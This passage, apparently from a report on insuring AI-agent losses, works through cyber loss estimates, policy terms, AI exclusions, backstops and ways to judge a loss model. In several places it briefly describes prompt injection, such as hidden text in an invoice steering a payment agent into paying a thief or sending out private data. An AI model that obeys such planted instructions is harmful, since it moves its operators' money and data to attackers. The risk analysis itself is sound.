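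The figure of $5 billion to $15 billion does appear on a blog, in merginit's *Incident Report*, but as a cost per hour and without a source. The top of that range is more than the whole world economy produces in an hour, about $13 billion, yet the fault was at one company. Even as a total for the whole outage, $5 billion is about 20 times Forrester's estimate. Estimators should leave this figure out until somebody publishes the calculation behind it.

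### Whether the catalogues contained these events

Vendors show their event catalogues mainly to clients, so outsiders rely largely on what vendors say after an event. Insurance Journal's *CyberCube* (2025) reported that, after the AWS outage, CyberCube said this type of event was "modeled, priced for". That is easy to believe, because Lloyd's had published cloud outage scenarios years before.

The CrowdStrike outage partly matched the scenarios already in the catalogues. Guy Carpenter could build its estimate from them, but it had to rescale them to fit the event.

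A year before NotPetya, RMS and the University of Cambridge described five kinds of cyber accumulation. These included extortion, but not code that spreads through a trusted update and permanently destroys data, so they appear to have missed this kind of attack. Widespread malware has since become a standard scenario, including at Lloyd's.

Vendors add events to their scenario catalogues after they happen, so finding something like NotPetya in a current catalogue is weak evidence that the vendor anticipated it. An insurer can test a catalogue fairly by keeping a dated copy and checking it after the next event. The same practice would be useful for AI agents, because after an incident somebody will almost certainly say that the scenario was obvious.

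### How close the early estimates came

For CrowdStrike, five firms published ranges for the insured loss soon after the crash:

| Estimate by | Insured loss |
|---|---|
| Coalition, an insurer (US losses) | $270m to $960m |
| Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker | $300m to $1bn |
| CyberCube | $400m to $1.5bn |
| Parametrix | $540m to $1.08bn |
| Guidewire | $1bn to $3bn |

The highest figure is 11 times the lowest, and Guidewire's range starts where Guy Carpenter's ends. The firms disagreed this much even though they already knew the cause of the crash and roughly how long it had lasted. According to Artemis, Coalition thought its least credible assumption was probably the share of computers affected, and said changing it could lower its estimate to $270 million or less.

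Later evidence points towards the lower figures, though it comes from insurers' experience rather than a new industry total. Adrian Cox, chief executive of the insurer Beazley, had expected an industry loss in the low single-digit billions. Yet Intelligent Insurer's *Beazley rides CrowdStrike easy street on below-par notifications* (2024) reports that Beazley's customers sent in only a small fraction of the notices that followed earlier, less famous events. Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on* reports that people in the industry called the outage's financial effect negligible a year later.

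Whether such ranges are useful depends on the decision. Worldwide cyber premiums were about $15 billion in 2024, so even Guidewire's $3 billion estimate was only a fifth of a year's premiums, and insurers could tell within days that they would survive. But an insurer with a 5% share of the market could expect to pay anything from about $14 million to $150 million, a range too wide to be much help in deciding how much to set aside for claims.

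The AWS estimate had an even wider range, with an upper end 15 times the lower end. CyberCube expected most outcomes to fall near the lower end and set the upper end to allow for facts that might still emerge. Insurance Journal put the likely loss at about $40 million. That doesn't fit very well with CyberCube's statement that the event would cost cyber insurers a low- to mid-single-digit percentage of premiums, since $40 million is only about 0.3% of $15 billion in premiums.

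None of this tests the annual rates, because the estimates were made after the events had happened. The CrowdStrike outage provides a weak check. CyberCube wrote that it could be the largest single loss in about 20 years of dedicated cyber insurance, yet CyberCube's model produces a loss of this size every two to six years on average. If the true figure is six years, the chance of no such loss in the previous five years is 43%, so its absence would not be surprising. If the figure is two years, the chance falls to 8%, which would suggest that the model overstates how often medium-sized losses happen. However, the Change Healthcare attack may have cost insurers as much as the low end of CyberCube's loss range for CrowdStrike, in which case those five years did include such a loss.

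Actuarial Review warns that several medium-sized losses, which it calls "Kitty Cats," could add up in a single year. Four events at $500 million each would equal about 13% of a year's premiums, and a reinsurance contract that covers only a single very large event might pay nothing.

### Why insurers paid so much less than the total

Parametrix expected insurers to bear 10% to 20% of its CrowdStrike total. For NotPetya the share was about 30%.

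The simplest reason is that most companies have little or no cyber insurance. The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, estimates that about 90% of cyber risk is uninsured (cited in Araullo, 2026, *Cyber re/insurance market hits new high as AI risks reshape coverage*). By comparison, Munich Re reports that insurance covered 48% of losses from natural hazards in 2025.

Even insured companies often recover only part of their loss. After an attack in 2025, the British retailer Marks & Spencer recovered £100 million from insurers. Based on figures in S&P Global (2025), its lost profit and other costs in the following half-year came to about £426 million, so insurance covered less than a quarter. Another retailer, Co-op, expected an attack to cut its annual profit by £120 million. It was insured for the cost of responding to the attack but was not claiming for its losses.

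Policies also exclude the first hours of an interruption, a waiting period that Guy Carpenter says is usually 4 to 12 hours. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after about 90 minutes, and CyberCube cites data that 90% of systems were working again about 19 hours after the update went out. For many companies, most of the outage therefore fell within the waiting period. Claims were also limited because some policies pay less, or nothing, when there was no attacker (Fortune, 2024). In the AWS case, Amazon might also compensate some of its customers.

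Low limits matter more as an outage gets longer. Suppose that a company loses $100,000 for every hour offline and has a policy with an eight-hour waiting period and a $5 million limit:

| Outage | Company's loss | Insurer pays | Insured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | $1m | $0.2m | 20% |
| 5 days | $12m | $5m | 42% |
| 20 days | $48m | $5m | 10% |

A five-day outage is 12 times as long as a ten-hour one but costs the insurer 25 times as much, up to the policy limit. An insurer that judged its exposure from a run of ten-hour outages would therefore be badly unprepared for a five-day one. An estimator also cannot apply the 10% to 20% from the CrowdStrike outage to a different event.

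The gap between claims and total losses can also look bigger than it is. *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (Hinton, 2026) describes a comparison by Cyberwrite, a company that sells risk models. Cyberwrite compared 26 well-documented incidents with a study of 69,683 insurance claims, in which only 2.5% of claims from large companies exceeded $22 million. The worst incident cost about $3.1 billion, or 140 times that $22 million cut-off. Comparing famous disasters with a cut-off for ordinary claims will produce a huge ratio. The comparison is still good evidence that a claims file can leave out the largest losses, but it is a poor way to estimate how much a typical company is underinsured.

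### What ten quiet years can show

In 2023, the vendors' models estimated the 1-in-200-year loss for the world's cyber insurers at $16 billion to $33 billion. No cyber event has caused an insured loss close to that range. NotPetya's insured loss was at most about a fifth of the lower figure, and most of it wasn't insured under cyber policies.

The market's results also look steady. US cyber insurance claims rose by almost 40% in 2024, the year of the CrowdStrike outage and the Change Healthcare attack, according to NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025). Yet insurers' losses that year were only 48.7% of premiums. They rose to 53% in 2025, according to Hinton's *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (2026). But a $16 billion loss would exceed a year's cyber insurance premiums worldwide.

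It is tempting to conclude that the models exaggerate. But if a loss that large really has a 1-in-200 chance each year, and the years are independent, the chance of ten years without one is

(1 − 1/200)^10 = 0.951

or about 95%. Ten quiet years are exactly what anyone who trusted the model should have expected. Unfortunately, they are also quite likely if the model is far too optimistic:

| True yearly chance of such a loss | Chance of ten years without one |
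|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 95% |
| 1 in 50 | 82% |
| 1 in 20 | 60% |
| 1 in 10 | 35% |

Someone who initially thought annual chances of 1 in 200 and 1 in 20 were equally likely to be correct would, after ten years without the loss, put the probability that 1 in 200 is correct at 61%. The loss could also be much rarer than the model assumes, say 1 in 2,000, and the record would look the same. If the true rate is 1 in 200, insurers would have to wait about 600 years for a 95% chance of seeing one such loss.

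The record is also subject to survivorship bias. Today's cyber insurers, prices and models all come from a history without such a catastrophe. If one had struck in 2015, some of these insurers would probably have left the market or failed, and the rest would be charging more and using different models. Because people can only study a market that survived, its record tends to make the business look safer than it is. The quiet years may also be making insurers less careful. By early 2026, US cyber insurance prices had fallen for eight quarters in a row, even though claims were rising.

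Modellers have so little history to work from that they have to ask experts about extreme events. Insurance Business' *Ransomware still dominates, but systemic events are harder to model* describes a Munich Re survey on malware that infects a quarter of all systems and on cloud outages that last more than 72 hours. The respondents thought such long outages were possible but unlikely. No recorded event comes close to either scenario. The AWS outage lasted up to 12 hours, and the CrowdStrike update crashed fewer than 1% of Windows computers.

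### Which lessons apply to agents

NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage both spread through updates that customers had good reason to trust, as a tampered connector for AI agents would. NotPetya also crippled companies the attackers may never have considered, so an insurer should list every user of a component, not only the likely targets.

The Cloudflare outage disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude, according to merginit, so a company that kept one as a backup for the other may have lost both. A list of customers by model provider wouldn't show this shared dependency. Insurers also need to know which networks and cloud services the providers rely on.

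Fast repair is much less reassuring when an agent is compromised than in an outage, because restoring service doesn't bring back money or customer records the agent has already sent away.

Suppose 500 companies install an update to a payment connector, and its maker withdraws the update after 90 minutes. If the update only stops their agents from working, each company loses 90 minutes of processing. That is shorter than any usual waiting period for business interruption cover, so insurers pay nothing. But if an attacker has altered the update so that each agent pays a thief up to a bank cap of $2 million a day, the companies could lose $1 billion before the maker withdraws it. The waiting period wouldn't reduce that loss, because the money is gone whether or not the agents stop working.

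NotPetya is a better precedent for this kind of damage than any of the outages, because its victims couldn't recover by waiting for a supplier to fix a fault. Since it is a single event from nine years ago, analysts can use it to design a scenario but not to estimate how often one would occur.

Munich Re expects AI agents to increase the frequency of attacks more than their severity in the near term. If that is right, insurers will see more events of a familiar size and learn little about the worst case. Cyber insurers could start with low limits and raise them as claims data built up. Trout and colleagues doubt this will work for agents, because the technology changes faster than claims data can accumulate.

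## Converting total damage into insured loss

The last step in a catastrophe model applies each policy's terms to the damage to calculate how much of the loss insurers pay and how much their customers bear. Small differences in policy wording can change the insurers' share from most of the damage to none of it.

### Retention, limit and sublimit

A retention works much like a deductible, and a sublimit is a lower limit on one kind of loss within the same policy. If D is the damage, R the retention and L the limit or sublimit that applies, the insurer pays

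min(L, max(0, D − R))

Suppose a flaw in a shared model costs 120 insured companies $1 million each. Every policy has a $250,000 retention and a $500,000 limit on AI losses. Each company bears the first $250,000 of its loss, its insurer pays the next $500,000, and the company bears the remaining $250,000. Insurers therefore pay $60 million of the $120 million total.

| Change to the example | Total damage | Insurers pay | Companies bear |
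|---|---|---|---|
| None | $120m | $60m | $60m |
| Limit on AI losses rises to $5 million | $120m | $90m | $30m |
| Retention rises to $600,000 | $120m | $48m | $72m |
| Damage doubles to $2 million each | $240m | $60m | $180m |
| Policies exclude failures of the model provider | $120m | $0 | $120m |

In the fourth row the damage doubles and insurers pay nothing extra, because every policy had already reached its limit.

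An estimator also has to apply the terms to each policy separately, not to the average loss. If 60 of the companies lost $1.8 million each and the other 60 lost $200,000 each, the total damage would still be $120 million and the average $1 million. But insurers would pay only $30 million, because the smaller losses fall below the retention and the limit caps payment on the larger ones.

### Several terms in one policy

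Most policies combine these terms. A cyber policy for the distributor might have a $50 million limit, a $1 million retention, a $250,000 sublimit on stolen payments and a 12-hour waiting period before it covers an interruption. Applied to the two totals for the distributor's agent, the terms have this effect:

| | Damage if the bank's cap holds | Amount covered | Damage if the cap fails | Amount covered |
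|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen payments | $6m | $0.25m | $40m | $0.25m |
| Exposed records | $20m | $20m | $20m | $20m |
| Interruption at $1m a day | $5m | $4.5m | $20m | $19.5m |
| Total | $31m | $24.75m | $80m | $39.75m |
| After the $1m retention | | $23.75m | | $38.75m |

The distributor bears $7.25 million in the milder case and $41.25 million in the worse one. Total damage is 2.6 times as large in the worse case, but the distributor's share is almost six times as large, because nearly all the extra theft exceeds the sublimit. Buying a higher overall limit wouldn't help, since the claim doesn't reach the current $50 million limit in either case. The distributor should ask for a higher sublimit on stolen payments or buy separate crime insurance.

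The order of the steps depends on the contract. Some policies subtract both the waiting period and the retention from an interruption loss, as here, while others subtract only the larger of the two.

### One claim or many

An aggregation clause decides whether several related losses count as one claim. Suppose a thief steers an agent into paying 40 false invoices of $200,000 each, for a total of $8 million, and the policy has a $250,000 retention and a $5 million limit for each claim. The insurer owes the full $5 million if the invoices count as one claim, but nothing if they count as 40, because each invoice is below the retention.

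The customer doesn't always gain from having its losses treated as a single claim. With four thefts of $10 million each, the same policy would pay $5 million if they counted as one claim and, without a yearly limit, $20 million if they counted as four. So neither the insurer nor the customer can know in advance which reading it will want.

Trout and colleagues point out that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. The insurance on the buildings paid up to about $3.5 billion per event, and juries reached different answers for different insurers because their contracts were worded differently. Courts have traditionally looked at whether losses were close together in time and place. That test helps little when one bad dataset misleads agents in 30 countries over six months. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies should specify what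 makes separate losses count as one, for example by stating whether similar errors from one dataset are a single loss.

The same question arises between insurers and reinsurers. In the 120-policy example, suppose one insurer wrote all the policies and bought reinsurance for the part of any event's loss above $20 million, up to $60 million. If the whole attack is one event, the reinsurer pays $40 million. If the attacker struck in three waves of 40 companies and each wave counts as an event, each costs exactly $20 million and the reinsurer pays nothing, so the insurer's net loss is $60 million instead of $20 million.

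### Excluding failures of the model provider

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of the model provider for now, because no single customer can control the risk. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can absorb a very large AI loss at one company, but that an error at a provider creates "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" (reported in Leung and colleagues).

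In the 120-policy example, this exclusion reduces the insurers' loss from $60 million to zero, but the insured companies still lose $120 million in total. Anyone comparing insured-loss estimates from two years should therefore check whether the policy wording changed, because a fall could mean only that policyholders now bear more of the damage.

The zero is also less certain than it looks. If hidden text in an invoice steers an agent, lawyers could blame the provider whose model obeyed the text, the deployer that let the agent make payments, or the criminal who wrote the text. Trout and colleagues warn that without good logs it is often impossible to tell a fault in the model from a mistake in the deployer's setup, so such exclusions may just delay the uncertainty until someone makes a claim. An insurer usually has to prove that an exclusion applies. If it could do so for only 90 of the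 120 claims, it would pay $15 million on the other 30. Until courts have tested the wording, $60 million is the safer figure for the insurer's maximum.

### What silent cover did in 2017

Silent cover is cover that a policy gives by not mentioning a risk, as many property policies did for NotPetya in 2017.

In the best-known dispute, Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies after NotPetya disabled some 40,000 of its computers. The policies covered damage to data and software but excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. Several insurers refused to pay under that exclusion because Russian military intelligence was behind the attack.

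A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in December 2021. An appeals court agreed in May 2023, holding that the exclusion required some kind of military action and that an attack on an accounting-software company and its customers didn't qualify. The insurers still fighting the case, over roughly $700 million, settled on confidential terms in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear it.

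An insurer that assumed the war exclusion reduced its NotPetya exposure to zero would have waited more than six years to learn whether it was right. The exclusion was written long before such attacks, and the courts interpreted it as an ordinary reader would have understood it.

Lloyd's responded by requiring its syndicates to state in each policy whether it covered or excluded cyber losses. The rule applied to property damage policies from January 2020 and to other kinds of business in stages up to mid-2021. Since March 2023, Lloyd's has also required standalone cyber policies to exclude certain government-backed attacks, including those that seriously impair a country's ability to function. That wording is clearer, but an insurer would still have to establish who ordered an attack and how badly it impaired the country.

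The problem is harder with AI. According to Leung and colleagues, the question with silent cyber cover was usually whether a cyber event had caused some other loss, whereas AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool somebody used, the product that failed or just part of the background. A different policy can apply in each case.

Suppose $600,000 of each company's $1 million loss is stolen money, and every company also has a crime policy that doesn't mention AI, with a $100,000 retention and a $1 million limit. If the crime policies cover payments made by a deceived agent, insurers pay $500,000 per company, or $60 million in all, even if the provider exclusion stops the cyber policies from paying anything. An insurer therefore has to search all its lines of business for AI exposure before it can report a total. Trout and colleagues think most insured AI risk is currently in policies that don't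 mention AI, where portfolio managers can't see it and nobody charges for it.

### Where AI wording stands in late 2026

Insurers have started to remove some of this silent cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a Verisk unit that drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three of them:

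- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) from general liability policies.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for products and completed work.

Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Jergler that more insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use these forms, and expects those insurers to start using them soon. Other insurers, including W.R. Berkley, have filed their own exclusions. Trout and colleagues report that regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms filed so far. An insurer may not have added an approved form to a given customer's policy, so the estimator still has to read the policy.

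The ISO exclusions would make little difference to the distributor, because general liability insurance wouldn't normally cover money stolen from the distributor's own account. That insurance pays when a business injures other people or damages their property, so the exclusions matter far more to a company whose agent runs machinery. The exclusions also define generative AI as any trained system that can create text, images, code or other content, which puts a chatbot that only answers questions in the same category as an agent that can transfer money.

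Cyber policies are more important for compromised agents, and their wording is still changing. Rooprai and Saini report that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing theirs after incidents such as the Hugging Face breach. It is unclear whether an autonomous agent fits a policy's definition of an attacker. Hugging Face could say that an outsider broke in, but OpenAI's costs came from its own agents. A policy that covers break-ins by outsiders might therefore pay Hugging Face but not OpenAI for the same incident.

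Coverage may also be disputed when an agent is steered, because the agent uses a login that its owner gave it. Leung and colleagues ask whether prompt injection counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System", a phrase that insurers use in cyber policies to define coverage. The distributor could argue that the thief had no permission to give the agent orders, and its insurer could reply that nobody broke into anything. The distributor should settle this in writing when it buys the policy.

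Some insurers now sell affirmative cover, which explicitly covers AI losses. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured against model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes. Armilla, which launched a product backed by Lloyd's insurers in April 2025, focuses on hallucinations and AI liability, and Coalition focuses on deepfakes. Many of these products mainly cover poor model performance or copyright infringement, so a buyer can't assume they cover a hijacked payment agent. Trout and colleagues put the highest limits at $50 million and consider that 10 to 100 times too low for the largest deployments. They also describe the policies as expensive, hard to get and often narrow.

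Leung and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of these products. Three people coded how each of 14 affirmative products, six older types of policy and six exclusions treats 55 AI threats. The coders relied largely on insurers' public statements, and counted a threat as covered if a product page named it. Leung and colleagues therefore call their count of covered threats an upper bound. The count can help a buyer decide which insurers to approach, but an estimator shouldn't use it to calculate payments.

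Trout and colleagues also say that better controls should come before insurance for an agent that can read private data, take in material from strangers and send messages outside the company. An attacker can use that material to order the agent to send out the private data. The distributor's agent has all three abilities. They mention a "rule of two", which allows an agent no more than two of them, and suggest that underwriters ask whether a company's staff know the rule.

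### Losses above every limit

The remaining loss may far exceed the cover anyone sells. Anthropic addressed this possibility in its share prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic told investors that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident. Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026) also quotes the company's admission that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

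*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Insurance cannot cover existential risks.

The warning is only weak evidence about the size of a plausible loss. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding one, and the reported warning includes no amount. Insurers' capacity also depends on the risk being insured. They paid more than $100 billion worldwide for natural disasters in 2024, but they had charged premiums for those risks and bought reinsurance against them. Worldwide cyber premiums were only about $15 billion in 2025.

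Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover somebody else's losses or legal costs with no maximum. Software companies most often make such promises for copyright and patent claims, so these may not apply to hijacked agents. If one does apply, the developer's contracts don't cap its loss the way policy limits cap an insurer's.

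Caps on liability may not hold either. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports Anthropic's warning that its contractual caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what agents do. The law is unsettled on whether an agent's action is a product or a service, and on when it binds the company that deployed the agent. If 1,000 customers each lost $1.2 million and each contract had a $100,000 cap, the caps would reduce Anthropic's liability from $1.2 billion to $100 million. An estimate of the developer's maximum loss should include the case in which a court rejects the caps.

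Sellers reports that insurance didn't fully cover Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. No agent was involved, but the case shows that a developer can have large uninsured losses without a catastrophe.

### A developers' mutual and the nuclear model

Trout and colleagues name several ways to pay for losses that ordinary insurers can't cover, including a mutual owned by AI developers, catastrophe bonds and government backstops.

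The closest precedent for the mutual is US nuclear liability law. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires the operator of a large reactor to buy private liability insurance, currently $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. Together the two layers provide about $16 billion. Operators aren't liable beyond that, and Congress has promised only to consider what to do about any further losses. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has cost several times $16 billion.

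Under this arrangement, each operator has a financial reason to care about safety at the others' plants. A developers' mutual could have the same effect, and its members would understand the technology better than most insurers do. But it would have far fewer contributors than the roughly 95 reactors that share the nuclear bill. If eight AI developers had to raise $15 billion, each would owe almost $1.9 billion, perhaps just as customers were abandoning AI products. An attack that works on one developer's model may also work on another's, whereas reactors rarely fail together.

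Nuclear law also makes it clear which insurance pays, because the operator's policy covers suppliers and anyone else who is liable for the accident. With AI, lawmakers would have to choose whether to require such a policy from one developer or from thousands of deployers. The developer is easier to find and has more money, but the deployer decides whether the agent is allowed to pay out $2 million a day.

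### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond moves part of the risk to investors. They put up the money in advance, and a trustee holds it. If no catastrophe occurs before the bond ends, the investors get their money back with high interest. For example, an insurer could sell a $200 million bond that starts paying when its AI losses from one event pass $500 million. At $600 million the investors lose half their money, and at $700 million they lose all of it.

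The insurer doesn't have to worry about whether investors can pay, because the trustee already has the cash, but persuading investors to buy the bonds is difficult. They like hurricane bonds because storms have nothing to do with the stock market, but an AI catastrophe could easily bring down technology shares in the same week. They also want a modelled probability of losing their money, which for AI agents would be mostly guesswork. The market is also small, with a little over $50 billion of catastrophe bonds held in 2025, nearly all for natural disasters. That is about half of the $100 billion in direct damage that Trout and colleagues use for their worst case.

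### Terrorism insurance after 2001

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, reinsurers stopped covering terrorism and many insurers excluded it. In November 2002, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses. In return, the government shares very large losses. Under the 2019 renewal, which runs through 2027, an insurer first pays losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines, and the government then pays 80% of the rest. The scheme applies only if the industry's losses exceed $200 million, and it stops at $100 billion a year.

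An insurer with $1 billion in such premiums and $700 million in claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The government would pay the other $400 million.

The scheme can apply to cyber policies, but it probably wouldn't cover most attacks on AI agents. The Treasury has to certify that an attack endangered life, property or infrastructure and that it was meant to coerce the public or the government, which a gang steering 1,000 payment agents for profit doesn't intend. A backstop for AI would need a trigger based on the size of the loss or the failure of a shared component, rather than on the attacker's motive.

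### Whether a backstop weakens care

The main argument for a government backstop is that insurers may leave the market just when businesses need them. Trout and colleagues recall that the loss of terrorism cover halted construction and grounded aircraft. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) argues that this retreat is a reason for the US government to act now. A government would probably rescue victims of a large enough disaster anyway, and agreeing on a scheme in advance at least lets it set conditions first.

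Against this, a company that won't have to pay for a disaster has less reason to prevent it. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. It prevents an average of $50 million in damage a year, so it is well worth buying. Whether the developer gains from it depends on who pays:

| Who pays for the catastrophe | Developer's average yearly saving from the safeguard |
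|---|---|
| Developer pays the full $100 billion | $50m |
| Developer can pay $30 billion before it goes bankrupt | $15m |
| Backstop limits the developer's share to $5 billion | $2.5m |
| Same backstop, with a yearly fee equal to the government's expected cost | $50m |

A purely selfish developer would buy the safeguard only in the first and last cases. The second row shows that incentives are too weak even without a backstop, because bankruptcy limits what a company can lose. A free backstop weakens them further. A fee based on risk would restore them, but setting it would require distinguishing a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 2,000 chance, which no available evidence allows.

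The terrorism scheme charges insurers nothing in advance. If the government pays out, it can recover money later through a surcharge on policyholders, and careful and careless businesses pay at the same rate. This matters less for terrorism because the owner of an office tower can do little to stop an attack. Developers and deployers of AI agents have much more control over the risk, so copying the scheme for AI would probably weaken the incentive to take precautions more than the original did.

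A better design would make each company and its insurer bear a large first share of the loss, and refuse help to deployers that lack basic controls, such as a payment cap that the agent can't change. An insurer with $300 million of its own at stake has good reason to check for that cap before selling the policy.

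## Judging whether an estimate can be trusted

Directors, underwriters and regulators usually have to decide whether to rely on a loss estimate that somebody else made. There are serious objections to estimating this kind of loss at all, and a reviewer should know them and the replies to them before checking the figure.

### Attackers choose where to strike

Insurance works best when losses happen at random, and Leung and colleagues put randomness first among the conditions that make a risk insurable. Thieves don't choose their victims at random. Suppose a gang can attack the payment agents of three companies and always picks the one with the highest average haul:

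| Company | Chance of success | Haul if it succeeds | Average haul per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | $10m | $1.0m |
| B | 5% | $16m | $0.8m |
| C | 2% | $30m | $0.6m |

The gang attacks only A, so B and C have clean records. If A improves its controls and halves the gang's chance of success, the gang's average haul from attacking A falls to $0.5 million, and it moves on to B. A's past claims now overstate its risk, and B's clean record is no guide to its own. A successful attack also now earns the gang $16 million instead of $10 million, even though the only change was A's better controls.

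Insurers had the same problem with terrorism. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, writes that before September 11, 2001, insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Chicago's O'Hare Airport then had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

Modelling firms released terrorism models within about a year. They asked security experts how often attacks might happen, and RMS used game theory to distribute the attacks across possible targets, assuming that terrorists weigh a target's value against its defences. To control how much they insured in one place, insurers also used fixed scenarios, such as a large truck bomb, and added up everything they covered within a few hundred metres of the blast.

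It's hard to say how well this worked, because the United States has had no terrorism loss since 2001 large enough to test the rates against. Trout finds some evidence that prices differ by industry, and reports that underwriters are very uncertain about the models but consider them better than nothing.

The best reply comes from the fixed scenarios. An attacker's choices determine which company suffers a loss and how often, but have much less effect on how much it can lose. The distributor's $80 million is based mainly on what its agent can reach, not on a count of past attacks. This reply supports an estimate of the maximum loss, but not of the average yearly loss, which an insurer needs to set a premium.

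### Technology that changes within a policy year

Trout and colleagues warn that a customer's risk can change materially between the start of a policy and its renewal. Attackers are also getting faster. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) describes a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. A company that has always installed security updates once a month is therefore much easier to attack than it used to be.

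If the rate of successful attacks doubled every six months, the average rate over a one-year policy would be 2.2 times the rate on the first day. Over a six-month policy, it would be 1.4 times. An insurer can therefore reduce the error by writing shorter policies or by charging for the expected increase, although it has to guess how fast the rate will rise.

An estimate should stay valid longer if it relies on limits enforced outside the model than if it relies on how often the current model obeys hidden instructions. For example, a bank's $2 million daily cap limits theft to the same daily amount whichever model the agent uses, as long as the bank enforces it.

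### Guesses that look like measurements

A rate of "once in 215 years" may come from a red-team result, a guess about the other controls and an assumed tail index, even though it looks like a count of past incidents. Standard AI benchmarks don't solve this problem because, as Gallagher Re puts it, they are "not designed to predict real-world loss". They also don't measure whether failures would hit many customers at once, and outsiders can't run them on models that a developer has restricted to selected partners.

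*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* acknowledges that agents have no claims histories, so it takes its losses from scenarios. It uses real losses from elsewhere only to check that the amounts are sensible, not to estimate how often losses happen. Its aim is to see whether a conclusion holds under different assumptions, rather than to set final prices. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, similarly advised that because there had been so few nuclear power accidents, the regulator should use risk estimates to supplement engineering analysis and never as the main basis for a decision.

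A decision about safeguards depends on how likely a failure is, even if nobody estimates the probability. Suppose the distributor could pay $100,000 a year for a second check at the bank that would stop the cap from failing. If the cap fails during an attack, the loss is $49 million higher. The check therefore pays for itself on average if such a failure would otherwise happen more than once every 490 years.

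The distributor guessed that a harmful action would occur once every ten years and that the cap would fail in one of every 20 cases, so a harmful action would get past the cap once in 200 years. The check is worth buying at that rate, and would still be if the true rate were half as high. If the true rate were a tenth as high, the check would be a waste of money. The directors need to judge only whether the guess could be too high by more than a factor of about two and a half, which doesn't require a precise probability. If they can't agree on that, the estimate hasn't settled whether to buy the check, and somebody should tell them so.

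### Buyers who prefer a lower figure

The Decoder's *Insurers turn to generative AI for catastrophe modeling* cites a modeller who told the Financial Times that insurers "will generally purchase the model that allows them to do more business", meaning the one with the lower loss estimate. Insurers do have this incentive, but one person's opinion doesn't show how common the practice is.

An insurer's choice of model can distort its estimate even if every model is unbiased. Suppose three models are each right on average, with independent errors of typically 30%. An insurer that always picks the lowest of the three estimates will underestimate the loss by about 25% on average, putting a $100 million loss at about $75 million. The market is unlikely to correct this quickly, because an insurer can use a bad model for decades before a 1-in-200-year loss exposes the error.

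A reviewer can ask which models the insurer tried, what result each one gave, and whether the insurer chose a model before or after seeing the results. The answers may have to come from an outside firm rather than the insurer. Green (2026) reports in *Cat losses topped $100 billion six years running. Who checks the models?* that insurers and brokers still depend on outside firms to explain what their catastrophe models show.

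### The nuclear precedent

The most encouraging counterexample is nuclear power. Trout and colleagues write that insurers' pricing was "remarkably accurate" at least as early as the 1970s, despite very limited data. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents, and so has a commercial interest in people believing that insurers can price new technologies. The claim may still be right, but this interest is a good reason to check the evidence.

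Trout's 2025 paper gives that evidence in more detail. It cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). A government-commissioned study had put the figure at once in 20,000. Trout adds that a 1992 review showed the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

Neither source supports this very well. *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981) gives premiums that imply accident rates of very roughly 1 in 200 to 1 in 500 per reactor-year. But insurers set those premiums in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident. By then, US reactors of the usual type had run for about 500 reactor-years with one such accident, so simple division would have given much the same answer. *Status Report on Changes in the Probability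 of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor, 1992) compares the safety of plants in different years and does not assess the accuracy of insurers. It also warns of "large uncertainties" in the absolute rates.

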